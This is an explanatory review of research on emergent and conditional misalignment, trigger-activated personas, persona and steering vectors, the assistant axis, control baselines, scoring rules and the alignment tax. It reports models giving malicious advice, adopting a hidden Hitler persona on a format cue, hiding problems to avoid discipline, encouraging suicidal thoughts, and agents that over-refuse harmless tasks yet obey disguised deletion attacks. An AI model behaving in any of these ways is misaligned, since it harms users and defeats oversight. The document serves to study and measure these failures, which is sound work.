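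Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but a model that refuses less often is not necessarily malicious. Some of the change was welcome, since Qwen-7B refused 10.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest after the safety unlearning, down from 51.5%. The experiment shows that removing a disposition in one area can weaken it in others, which is a narrower effect than the hostility Betley and colleagues observed.

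### Fixes that fail in certain contexts

Fixes for emergent misalignment may work only on the questions developers test. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) examined three common ones: mixing the bad training data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterward, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the bad examples so that the behavior seems appropriate.

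To test the effect of mixing harmful and safe training data, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. In one version, 20% of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who felt bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. On TruthfulQA questions that didn't mention the sea, the model was as accurate as before training.

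The gap was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard conditions. The rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

Training on harmless data afterward worked better. After 10,000 such examples, the misbehavior rate was close to zero on standard questions and averaged 0.41% with the coding format. Misbehavior was still substantial on two of the eight questions, but the average was a large improvement.

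Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that is meant to tie the bad behavior to that instruction instead of the model's usual character. In one experiment, the training data gave GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona, which appeared when a prompt used a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When the instruction was absent, seven of them gave the name in 1% of answers or fewer. Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%. In some models, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back.

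*Conditional misalignment* also weakens one of Betley and colleagues' original controls. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code meant for teaching looked normal on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing for a class.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that the fixes still have value because they often eliminate misbehavior in ordinary contexts and make it less common in others. But the fixes seem to suppress the misbehavior more than remove it. Inoculation may also have side effects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), another team found that inoculation made two of six models more willing to follow explicit requests for the behavior it was supposed to prevent.

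### Persona vectors

A more direct way to control a model's character is to steer its traits. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. These are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can compute one from just a plain description of the trait.

Developers can subtract the vector while the model writes, as in ordinary steering. They can also use preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights change less to produce it. Developers remove the vector after training, much as they remove the instruction in inoculation prompting.

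Chen and Arditi favor preventative steering over run-time steering because it better preserves MMLU accuracy. But run-time steering can also leave MMLU accuracy largely intact. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering 11 models along moral directions lowered MMLU by at most 2.25 points at the strengths used in its main experiments, and by less than one point for nine of the models. Stronger steering lowered the score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by up to 5.2 points but barely affected the version trained to follow instructions.

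A model's other behavior can change even when it loses little on MMLU. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) applied preventative steering at varying strengths to three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Within most series of tests, MMLU changed by no more than about two points and the answers stayed coherent, but refusals changed much more.

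When steered against hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled 22% of harmful requests, down from 61%, and Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 4.4%, down from 72.3%. Yet both models still hallucinated heavily, with trait scores of at least 70%, so the steering changed refusals more than it changed hallucination.

This side effect made the models safer, but preventative steering may have mostly undone damage from fine-tuning on hallucinated answers, which had apparently weakened the models' refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 8.2% to 11.9% in one test, but lowered it from 8.5% to about 6.5% in another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so chance may account for some of these smaller changes.

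Run-time steering on the original models, which had not undergone the harmful fine-tuning, pushed the traits below 6% and usually left coherence above 89%. The exception was steering Llama-3.1-8B against hallucination, which lowered coherence to 40% at the highest strength. Because the two methods started from different models, the results don't show which one offers the better trade-off.

### The assistant axis

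Persona vectors track one trait at a time. *The Assistant Axis*, which introduced activation capping, instead measures how far a model has moved from its usual character. The researchers told three models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and recorded each model's average activations while it answered questions. They then calculated

assistant axis = average activation as the normal assistant − average activation across the other roles

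An answer's position along this direction shows how assistant-like the model's activations are. Steering the activations away from the assistant end changed how the models described themselves. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally identified itself as a language model. With moderate steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience.

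Models also moved along the axis without any steering. They stayed near the assistant end in long conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions of their own nature. The farther a model had moved from that end, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

Capping, which keeps a model from moving too far from its usual character, made role-play attacks much less successful with no overall loss on four capability tests. One of the tests measured emotional intelligence, which the researchers suspected capping might weaken. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, uncapped Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced this behavior. An intervention can therefore make a model's character more stable without measurably reducing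 its competence.

Distance from the assistant persona is only a rough sign of bad character. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Requests for a particular literary voice also moved models away from the assistant persona. None of the four capability tests measured fiction writing, so a novelist might notice a loss that the tests missed.

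### Does a narrow rule change how a model understands itself?

*Claude's Constitution* suggests that training a model to follow even a well-meant rule might damage its character. Its example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics." If training enforces this rule even when the advice doesn't serve the user, the model may come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping people. That self-image could then affect its behavior in situations the rule never mentioned. Askell and colleagues describe this as their present understanding and give it as one reason they prefer good judgment and explained rules, though they still favor firm rules where mistakes would be very harmful.

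Emergent misalignment supports part of the argument, since narrow training sometimes has broad effects that depend on the apparent motive behind the behavior. There is also evidence that a model's earlier training changes what it learns from a set of examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed.

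*Follow the Norm* (2026) reports something close to the self-protective attitude in the constitution's example. After researchers fine-tuned a model on norm-breaking behavior, the reasons it gave for its actions shifted from following safety rules toward self-interest, such as hiding a problem to avoid disciplinary action. But the training data contained similar self-interested reasons, so the model may have copied them. Qwen gave self-interested reasons even before the fine-tuning.

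Other evidence suggests that an unexplained rule can stay narrow. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to put its final answers to math problems in a box. The model mostly didn't box its answers when asked for gift advice or technical instructions. When the training examples also included the reason "I put my final answer in a box," the habit spread to other subjects. Boxing an answer reveals little about anyone's motives, so a rule with moral significance might spread more easily. Still, the result suggests that explanations can broaden a rule's influence as well as improve it, so the quality of the explanation matters.

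Anthropic has found that demonstrations of good behavior are often not enough, and that teaching Claude why some actions are better than others can work better. This supports the constitution's recommendation to explain rules, but it doesn't show that unexplained rules damage a model's self-image. To test that, researchers could train one copy of a model on the rule about professional help and another on equally cautious advice given only when it serves the user, then compare their behavior on unrelated topics.

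### What a coherent character could mean in a test

The coherence scores in steering experiments measure whether a single answer is intelligible. A coherent character is a pattern across many answers, so a model can write clearly and still lack one.

| What should stay stable | Possible test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct when irrelevant details change | Ask matched questions with and without a cue | No misaligned answers about a road trip, but 8.7% about a fishing trip |
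| Identity during a conversation | Track the model's position on the assistant axis | Drift in conversations with distressed users |
| Reasons for acting | Compare the model's explanations before and after training | A shift from safety rules to self-interest |
| Behaviors that nobody meant to change | Score many behaviors before and after | More initiative after steering toward secure code |

MMLU, GSM8K and perplexity measure none of these directly. They use questions or passages that are mostly unrelated to one another, and they score accuracy or prediction rather than behavior. TruthfulQA comes closer because it tests whether a model repeats falsehoods, but it did not detect the problem in the model trained on poisonous fish recipes.

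A model that gave malicious advice in every context would have a stable, coherent character, but not a good one. The tests in the table are therefore most useful for comparing a modified model with an original whose behavior the developer already considers acceptable.

Testing for context-dependent misbehavior is especially difficult because the evaluator has to guess which cue triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing because they had put the poisonous fish recipes in the training data. A developer with millions of training examples may not know which ones are bad or what the bad ones have in common.

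## How can an evaluation tell an improved model from a broken one?

An evaluation can tell an improved model from a broken one only if it includes a test that a broken model would fail. Evaluators can compare an intervention with an equally disruptive change unrelated to the target behavior, and check how many of the remaining answers make sense. They must also decide how much lost ability to accept for better behavior, and different scoring rules can favor different interventions.

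### Equally disruptive controls

Suppose a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy makes a model agree with mistaken users less often. The vector may have weakened the model's tendency to please people, or it may have disturbed the activations so much that the answers became erratic, which would also reduce agreement. To separate these explanations, researchers can use a control vector that disturbs the model just as much but carries no information about sycophancy, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

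The simplest placebo is a vector of the same length that points in a random direction. But equal length doesn't guarantee equal disruption, because a model may barely react to a push in one direction and break down after an equally long push in another. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated text. Their measure is the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

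disruption = average of Σ P(w) × log( P(w) / P′(w) )

Here P(w) is the original model's probability for the next token w, and P′(w) is the steered model's. The average covers neutral prompts unrelated to the target behavior. If steering changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If it shifts the probabilities of two possible tokens from 50% each to 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.09.

Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every vector until its average divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behavior scores. They then compared a vector against sycophancy with 320 controls of each of three kinds:

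- **Random directions.** These carry no information about the behavior or the model.
- **Random directions in a busy region.** These combine the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.
- **Shuffled labels.** The researchers reused the pairs of examples behind the real vector, but chose at random which answer in each pair counted as sycophantic.

On 128 questions, the real vector moved Qwen3-14B's preference toward the non-sycophantic answer by an average of 4.23 on a logarithmic scale.

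| Control | Effect that 95% of the controls stayed below | Controls that beat the real vector | Controls with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Busy region | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

No random direction did as well as the real vector, so the vector's effect depended on its direction as well as on how much it disrupted the model. Reversing the vector also reversed the effect, to −3.90. Still, the random directions, which contained no information about sycophancy, produced an average apparent improvement of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's.

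The shuffled vectors are harder to interpret. Four of them beat the real vector, enough to fail the test the researchers had set in advance. But shuffling often left much of the original information in place. If the difference in activations pointed the same way in every pair, flipping some of the differences and then averaging them all would give a shorter vector that pointed either the same way as the real one or the opposite way. Once scaled up to cause as much disruption as the real vector, about half of the shuffled vectors would be identical to it.

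Real differences vary from pair to pair, so the problem is less extreme in practice. But the four shuffled vectors that won had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real one, so they were close to copies. Using more pairs doesn't automatically help. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these similarities with the result so readers can see how much information the shuffling removed.

Raj's random vectors had almost no effect, and shuffled and KL-matched controls gave similar results. An average near zero for shuffled vectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because the effects of vectors pointing forward and backward cancel out.

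### What passing a control leaves open

Outperforming the controls shows that the learned direction matters, but other directions may work nearly as well. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, vectors with a similarity of about 0.3 to the learned one produced 73% of its effect. This weakens any claim that the researchers found the model's only direction for sycophancy.

The vector may also do something different from what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues tested this by steering Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite against sycophancy. They used 64 facts and two versions of each prompt, one where the user gave a wrong answer and one where the user gave the right one, and scored each model in two ways.

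Steering raised the score of the correct answer in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of the four when the user was right. In those three, the models seem to have become more contrary rather than more truthful. A test with only mistaken users would have shown an improvement in all four.

Free-form answers gave a different result. When the user was wrong, three human raters found that DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often after steering. It did no worse when the user was right. Qwen gained less than two points, which could be due to chance. The evidence for truthfulness therefore depends on the model and the type of answer.

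Answer formats can mislead evaluators. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length. The average standardized effect was 4.94 with the original answer labels but about zero with the labels reversed. This suggests that the steering vectors encoded the labels as well as the meaning of the answers. A comparison with random vectors using only the original labels would not have revealed the problem.

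One random vector is also too few for a comparison. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers what happens in stories, used a single random vector, and it lowered the measured behavior by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. With only one, nobody can tell whether random vectors usually have this effect or this one was unusual. The intended vectors still had much larger effects, both raising and lowering the behavior, so the study's main contrast still holds.

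A control doesn't measure lost ability either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an intervention that blocked a small group of directions, linked to a reckless persona, while a model trained on harmful examples. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking an equally large random group changed nothing. The average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3. But the intervention also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data. That loss was welcome because the behavior was harmful, but the same side effect would matter to a developer trying to teach a useful skill.

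A control can also be poorly matched. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, made a steering vector from the difference between a normal model and a copy trained on insecure code. Steering the normal model with it produced coherent, harmful answers to 23.3% of 313 harmful prompts. A vector made the same way from secure code produced none.

This suggests that the insecure code was responsible. But the researchers used the same strength setting for both vectors without making them equally long, so the secure-code vector may have affected the model less. All 313 of the model's answers with that vector were coherent, which fits both explanations. Matching the two vectors by KL divergence would help to tell which explanation is right.

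The same idea could be used to test unlearning methods as well as steering. A developer could run the method on an unrelated forget set until the model's performance on neutral text fell as much as it did in the original run, then check whether its hazardous-knowledge score also fell as far. If it did, the original result would reflect general damage more than targeted forgetting.

### When answers stop making sense

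Cao and colleagues also varied the strength of the insecure-code vector. They used another model to score each answer for coherence from 0 to 100 and counted a score above 50 as coherent. A clear refusal could count as coherent, since the score doesn't measure safety. The 313 answers at three of the strengths divide as follows.

| Steering strength | Coherent and harmful | Coherent and not harmful | Incoherent |
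|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 312 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 23 | 250 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 309 |

At strength 5, many outputs were almost empty or consisted of stray formatting marks. The number of coherent answers had fallen from 313 to 63 and then to 4. An evaluator can count the incoherent answers in three ways, which give very different results.

| Treatment of incoherent answers | Bad answers at strength 1 | At strength 3 | At strength 5 |
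|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | 0.3% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Exclude them | 0.3% | 63.5% | 0% |
| Count them as failures | 0.3% | 92.7% | 98.7% |

Strength 5 looks slightly safer than strength 1 if gibberish counts as harmless, but it is the worst of the three if gibberish counts as a failure. Strength 3 looks much more harmful when gibberish is excluded than when it counts as harmless, because 40 of the 63 coherent answers at that strength were harmful. Excluding gibberish also gives strength 5 a perfect score, but from only four answers. A model that gave harmful answers half the time would produce four harmless ones about 6% of the time.

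The rate of coherent, harmful answers peaked at 37.4% at strength 2.5 and fell to zero at strength 5. An evaluator who looked only at that rate would have seen a large improvement as the model was breaking down. The vector was pushing the model toward harm at every strength, so it would be strange to read the zero as a sign of better values, and Cao and colleagues warn against reading it as a return to safe behavior.

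These experiments made a model worse, whereas developers usually steer models to remove harm. The same counting problem applies, and developers may find it harder to notice when they hope to see the rate fall.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* similarly counts an answer as misaligned only if it is coherent enough, so that gibberish isn't mistaken for malice. This requirement is reasonable for measuring how often a model gives usable harmful advice, but it becomes a problem when readers treat the answers that fail it as good behavior.

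Excluding incoherent answers can leave the original and modified models scored on different questions. If the modified model is coherent only on easy prompts, its rate of bad behavior describes only those prompts. An evaluator can make the comparison fairer by using only questions that both models answered coherently, though the result then covers only questions on which the modified model still works.

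*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, applies a related safeguard to its automatic judge. The judge can score an answer or mark it as a refusal. If the judge assigns less than 25% probability to those options combined, the researchers exclude the answer from the main analysis and report it separately.

Automatic judges can wrongly classify gibberish as dangerous. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned small models on harmless tasks and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Some models trained on multiple-choice exams began answering everything with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these replies as unsafe. For one of the models, the measured rate of harm rose as its writing became less predictable, and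 the researchers concluded that the classifier had mistaken a loss of capability for a decline in safety.

Luo and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings. It fell short of the accuracy they had required, so they based their verdicts on the human ratings. This check is especially important for damaged models because their outputs may be unlike anything in a judge's training data.

How an evaluator should count incoherent answers depends on the purpose of the test. If the test measures whether an attacker can get usable instructions, gibberish is harmless. If it measures what the model tends to do when it still works, the evaluator has reason to exclude gibberish, provided enough answers remain. A company deciding whether to release the model should count gibberish as a failure, at least on ordinary requests. Gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt may hurt nobody, but it is a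 sign that ordinary users may get gibberish too.

Publishing all three counts from the first table lets readers calculate any of the rates, so there is no need to choose one. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) similarly reports coherence as a separate result and never uses it to exclude data. In one experiment, the measured behavior rose to 0.995 at one steering strength, then dropped to about zero at a higher one. The coherence figures make it easy to see that the drop happened because the outputs had collapsed.

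### How scoring rules choose different winners

Even with reliable measurements, evaluators still have to weigh behavior against ability. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of test prompts and scores 70 on an ability test. Three developers each try an intervention, and a fourth replaces the model with a program that outputs nothing. The figures are invented. Removal and retention are

removal = 1 − (harmful rate after ÷ harmful rate before)

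retention = ability score after ÷ ability score before

| | Harmful answers | Ability score | Removal | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 70 | 0 | 1 |
| X | 2% | 35 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Y | 8% | 69 | 0.80 | 0.986 |
| Z | 15% | 70 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Outputs nothing | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

X removes the most harm of the three interventions but halves the ability score. Z does not lower the ability score, but it leaves more than a third of the harmful answers. Each of the three ranks first under some reasonable-sounding rule.

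| Rule | X | Y | Z | Outputs nothing | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal alone | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 1 | X |
| Equal average | 0.725 | 0.893 | 0.813 | 0.5 | Y |
| Average with 80% of the weight on removal | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.700 | 0.8 | X |
| Product | 0.475 | 0.789 | 0.625 | 0 | Y |
| Harmonic mean | 0.655 | 0.883 | 0.769 | 0 | Y |
| Most removal, keeping at least 75% of ability | Ruled out | 0.80 | 0.625 | Ruled out | Y |
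| Most removal, losing at most 3 points | Ruled out | 0.80 | 0.625 | Ruled out | Y |
| Most removal, losing at most half a point | Ruled out | Ruled out | 0.625 | Ruled out | Z |

### Reporting the scores separately

The most cautious option is to publish each score and let readers weigh them. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) does this for Auto Steer, a tool that turns a plain description of a behavior into a steering intervention. The paper compares Auto Steer with adding the description to the prompt, using 14 behaviors and 171 MMLU questions.

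| Llama-8B | Target behavior, out of 5 | Coherence, out of 5 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |

Combining the two methods gave the best behavior scores, but the other columns show that it also reduced accuracy. Someone who saw only the behavior scores would choose the combination and miss that loss. Some of the loss came from responses without a valid final answer, which the researchers counted as wrong. That rule is sensible for someone who needs an answer, but it means the accuracy score doesn't separate lost knowledge from lost fluency.

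Separate averages can still hide large differences between target styles. Auto Steer's overall accuracy was 46.3%, but it was 60.8% when the target was a concise style and only 24.7%, about what guessing would give, when the target was an educational one.

Reporting the scores separately can also fail to show which intervention to choose. Evaluators can reject an intervention that does worse than another on every score, but none of X, Y and Z does. The collateral damage ratio wouldn't settle the choice either, since an intervention can have a low ratio while removing very little of the bad behavior.

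### Averages, products and harmonic means

An average produces a ranking, but it lets a high score on behavior make up for any amount of lost ability. In the example, a program that outputs nothing gets 0.5 on an equal average, the same as the original model, which still gives all its harmful answers. If the weights change, X overtakes Y once removal gets more than about 76% of the weight, and the program that outputs nothing overtakes Y at about 83%. A developer who cares very much about safety could therefore choose weights that favor having no working model.

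This problem affected *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), by Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, a contest in which teams wrote programs to make a model forget stories and personal details. The final score averaged three equally weighted parts: how well the model forgot and retained the right documents, how well it hid which texts had been in its training data, and its MMLU accuracy.

On the 7-billion-weight model, team SHA256 had the highest average, 0.711, ahead of the eventual winner's 0.706. But its model's MMLU accuracy was 27.5%, close to the guessing rate. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team's own paper, reports that this score had fallen by 46%. The organizers disqualified the entry because they required an MMLU score above 37.1%, three-quarters of the original, to exclude methods that wreck a model while scoring well on forgetting.

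Ability had even less influence on the average than its one-third weight suggests. The original model scored about 50% on MMLU, and guessing gives 25%, so reducing the model to guessing would lower the average by only about 8 points out of 100 (25 ÷ 3). A team could more than make up for that with a higher forgetting score.

Multiplying the scores removes this loophole, because a zero on either one gives a total of zero. The first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used a product in 2023. As Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, more than 1,100 teams tried to make a program that guesses people's ages from photographs forget some of the people in its training data. The score was

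forgetting quality × (accuracy on retained data ÷ reference) × (accuracy on new data ÷ reference)

The reference in each fraction was the accuracy of a model trained from scratch without the deleted photographs, so an entry lost no points for a decline in accuracy that any true deletion would have caused. But retraining a large language model just to obtain a reference would usually cost too much.

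If an evaluator multiplies test scores together, small losses compound as the number of tests grows. A model that keeps 95% of its score on each of ten ability tests gets a combined score of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The harmonic mean, which TOFU also uses, stays at 0.95 for the same ten scores but still drops sharply if one score is very low.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. A judge scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer in unreadable prose gets 0 even if it does the other two perfectly. Prompting scored higher on this measure than every steering method tested.

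Even so, a harmonic mean falls only if one of the scores in it falls. AxBench's three steering scores don't include a knowledge test like MMLU, so a model could lose factual knowledge and still score high as long as its answers remained fluent and relevant.

Guessing can weaken all of these formulas. If the ability test in the example had four options per question, a model that picked letters at random would score about 25, for a retention of 25 ÷ 70, or 0.36. With perfect removal, its product would be 0.36 instead of 0. Subtracting the guessing rate first fixes this. It also makes X look worse, since only 10 of its 35 points are above chance:

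X's corrected retention = (35 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) = 0.22

### Minimum thresholds and capability budgets

A minimum threshold excludes any model that falls below a chosen level of ability, however well it behaves. SemEval excluded entries below its threshold and ranked the rest by their averages. Raj's capability budget excluded settings that lost too much ability, and the winner was the remaining setting that changed behavior most.

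The result depends heavily on the limit chosen. If the threshold in the example were 45% of the original ability instead of 75%, X would qualify and win on removal. Y wins with a budget of 3 points and Z with a budget of half a point, although their ability scores differ by only one point. A hard limit can also accept one model and reject another when the gap between them is smaller than the measurement error.

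Small budgets require large tests, which partly explains why so few of Raj's settings passed at 1 point. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions, so a half-point budget would need about 6,000 questions per test, compared with the up to 1,500 that Raj used.

The original model's score on the test must also be high enough to fall noticeably if the model is damaged. SemEval's second competition used a model with 1 billion weights, whose original MMLU score was already close to what guessing would produce. An MMLU threshold would have been almost meaningless, so the organizers didn't set one, and SHA256 finished second.

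Passing a threshold on one exam doesn't prove that a model still works. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that came second on the larger model and passed easily, with an MMLU score of 47.1%. But when the team examined the system, it answered a question about which city the Eiffel Tower is in by repeating the digit 6. Its score on 50 common-knowledge questions written in the style of the forget set had fallen from 0.88 to 0.35.

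The researchers suspect that the model learned the repetition as a shortcut, because part of the forget set was full of phone numbers and other digits. The habit had little chance to appear on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. A better threshold would cover several kinds of test, including written answers to harmless questions that resemble the forget set.

X, Y and Z can each win under some rule, so a developer who chooses the rule after seeing the results can justify almost any of them. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their tests and pass marks before looking at the outcomes. They later found that shuffled vectors often resemble the real one, which made the failed comparison weaker evidence against their steering vector. They reported this finding but did not change the original verdict of failure.

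## Should lost competence count as failure, as a cost, or as something other than alignment?

Evaluators can agree on every score and still disagree about whether an intervention worked. Suppose it stops nearly all of a model's harmful answers but halves its score on an ability test. On the cost view, the model is better aligned, and the lost ability is a separate drawback. On the failure view, the intervention failed because success requires the model to stay competent. On the category view, the model may be safer, but losing an ability didn't make it aligned.

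Counting lost competence as a cost works well for comparing methods that leave a working model, and counting it as failure works well for deciding whether to release one. Counting it as something other than alignment helps predict whether the safety will last.

### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is what developers give up by building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one, such as performance, time or computing power. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the maximum, aligning the system destroys all its performance, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and a useless one. Model A, which produces only gibberish, is close to that maximum.

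In a 2019 talk, Paul Christiano described two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. Companies and governments can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it, for example by making existing algorithms easier to align.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline.
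- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model OpenAI built it from.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned enough to release. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike thought it could later do the same in three.

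Competence lost in removing bad behavior is a performance tax. Developers can sometimes reduce one kind of tax by accepting more of another. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 before narrowing its biology classifier, accepting a performance tax to avoid a delay.

Leike suggests expressing a performance tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs to regain its old score. Suppose a model's success rate on programming problems falls from 70% to 50%. If it makes two independent attempts at each problem, and a reliable test picks out a correct one, it succeeds 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time. Two attempts take twice the computation of one, so a 100% tax more than makes up for the loss. This conversion doesn't work for erased knowledge, because a model that never gets a question right gains nothing from more attempts.

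The acceptable tax depends on what the model is for. Leike thinks even 10% might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch. AI systems that do alignment research don't have to compete for customers, so their tax could be much higher. If their research costs 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000% tax raises that figure to only 11%.

### What the tax has to buy

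The main advantage of the cost view is that it scores safety and competence separately, so a good score on one can't hide a poor score on the other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, similarly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

The main objection to counting lost competence as a cost is that a broken model can still be listed as aligned, just with a high safety tax. Calling a loss a tax implies that the developer got something in return, but the usual formula doesn't include any measure of safety. Sun and colleagues calculate the safety tax only from reasoning scores before and after training. SafeChain training made LIMO32B worse at science questions without making it any safer, yet the lost points would still count as a tax under this formula.

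Model A is a harder case because its harmful answers did stop. But deleting the model would also have stopped them, and few people would say that deletion aligns a model but sacrifices its competence.

A defender of the cost view can reply that the developer must first show what the intervention achieved. Comparing it with an equally disruptive control can help show whether it changed the target behavior more than general damage would have. If it did, the lost competence can reasonably count as a cost. This test rules out the worst cases, but it doesn't settle whether the model has better dispositions or has only lost an ability.

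### Can alignment make a model more capable?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, argues that some alignment methods make models more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to make the kind they prefer more likely. RLHF made models less toxic and so much more useful that the leading companies adopted it for commercial reasons. The essay quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that RLHF improved the abilities of large models, but that models with fewer than about 10 billion weights lost some ability.

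According to Leike, people preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the first InstructGPT did worse on some tests of question answering and translation, and mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning fixed most but not all of this. The alignment tax can therefore be negative for one ability and positive for another.

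A commenter on the essay objects that RLHF usually rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together. Training a model only for helpfulness would probably make it at least as capable as training it for both, so the harmlessness training may still reduce capability. The writers reply that the gain in capability is integral to how RLHF works.

Much of this disagreement comes from different baselines. An assistant trained with RLHF is more useful than a raw pretrained model, but it may be less useful than an assistant trained only to be helpful. Developers usually apply unlearning, steering or extra refusal training to a model that can already follow instructions, so the gains from RLHF are weak evidence that these interventions would also improve it.

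Small gains are possible even from that starting point. AltTrain, from In and colleagues, slightly raised R1-8B's average in math and coding, though a change that small could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues' formula would give a tax of zero here because it doesn't allow negative values, so it can't distinguish a method that improves reasoning from one that leaves it unchanged.

Another commenter points out that even if alignment research makes AI more capable on average, a safe version of a very powerful system could still be harder to build than a dangerous one. A negative alignment tax on today's models doesn't rule that out.

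### Competence as a condition of success

On the failure view, an assistant's purpose is to help people, so an intervention that leaves it unable to help defeats that purpose, even if it stops the harmful answers.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, make a similar argument about agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as moving money or deleting records. They define

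action alignment = competence AND restraint AND resistance

An action shows competence if it accomplishes what the user intended, restraint if it uses only the authority the user granted, and resistance if no attacker controls it. An agent that refuses a legitimate task fails on competence, so its refusal isn't aligned.

Li and Zhao call it a category error to treat an agent's lost capability as an alignment tax, because the training often doesn't make the agent safer. They cite experiments on models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The trained models failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, against 3% for the original model. Yet when an attacker disguised an order to delete a user's account as a software test, the original model refused and a trained one obeyed. The trained model carried out 78% of such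 attacks.

This is strong evidence against calling those losses a cost. It applies less to the virus example, because Li and Zhao accept that refusal can work when the harm lies in the text itself. They also recommend reporting competence, restraint and resistance separately, so their version of the failure view keeps the same information as the cost view.

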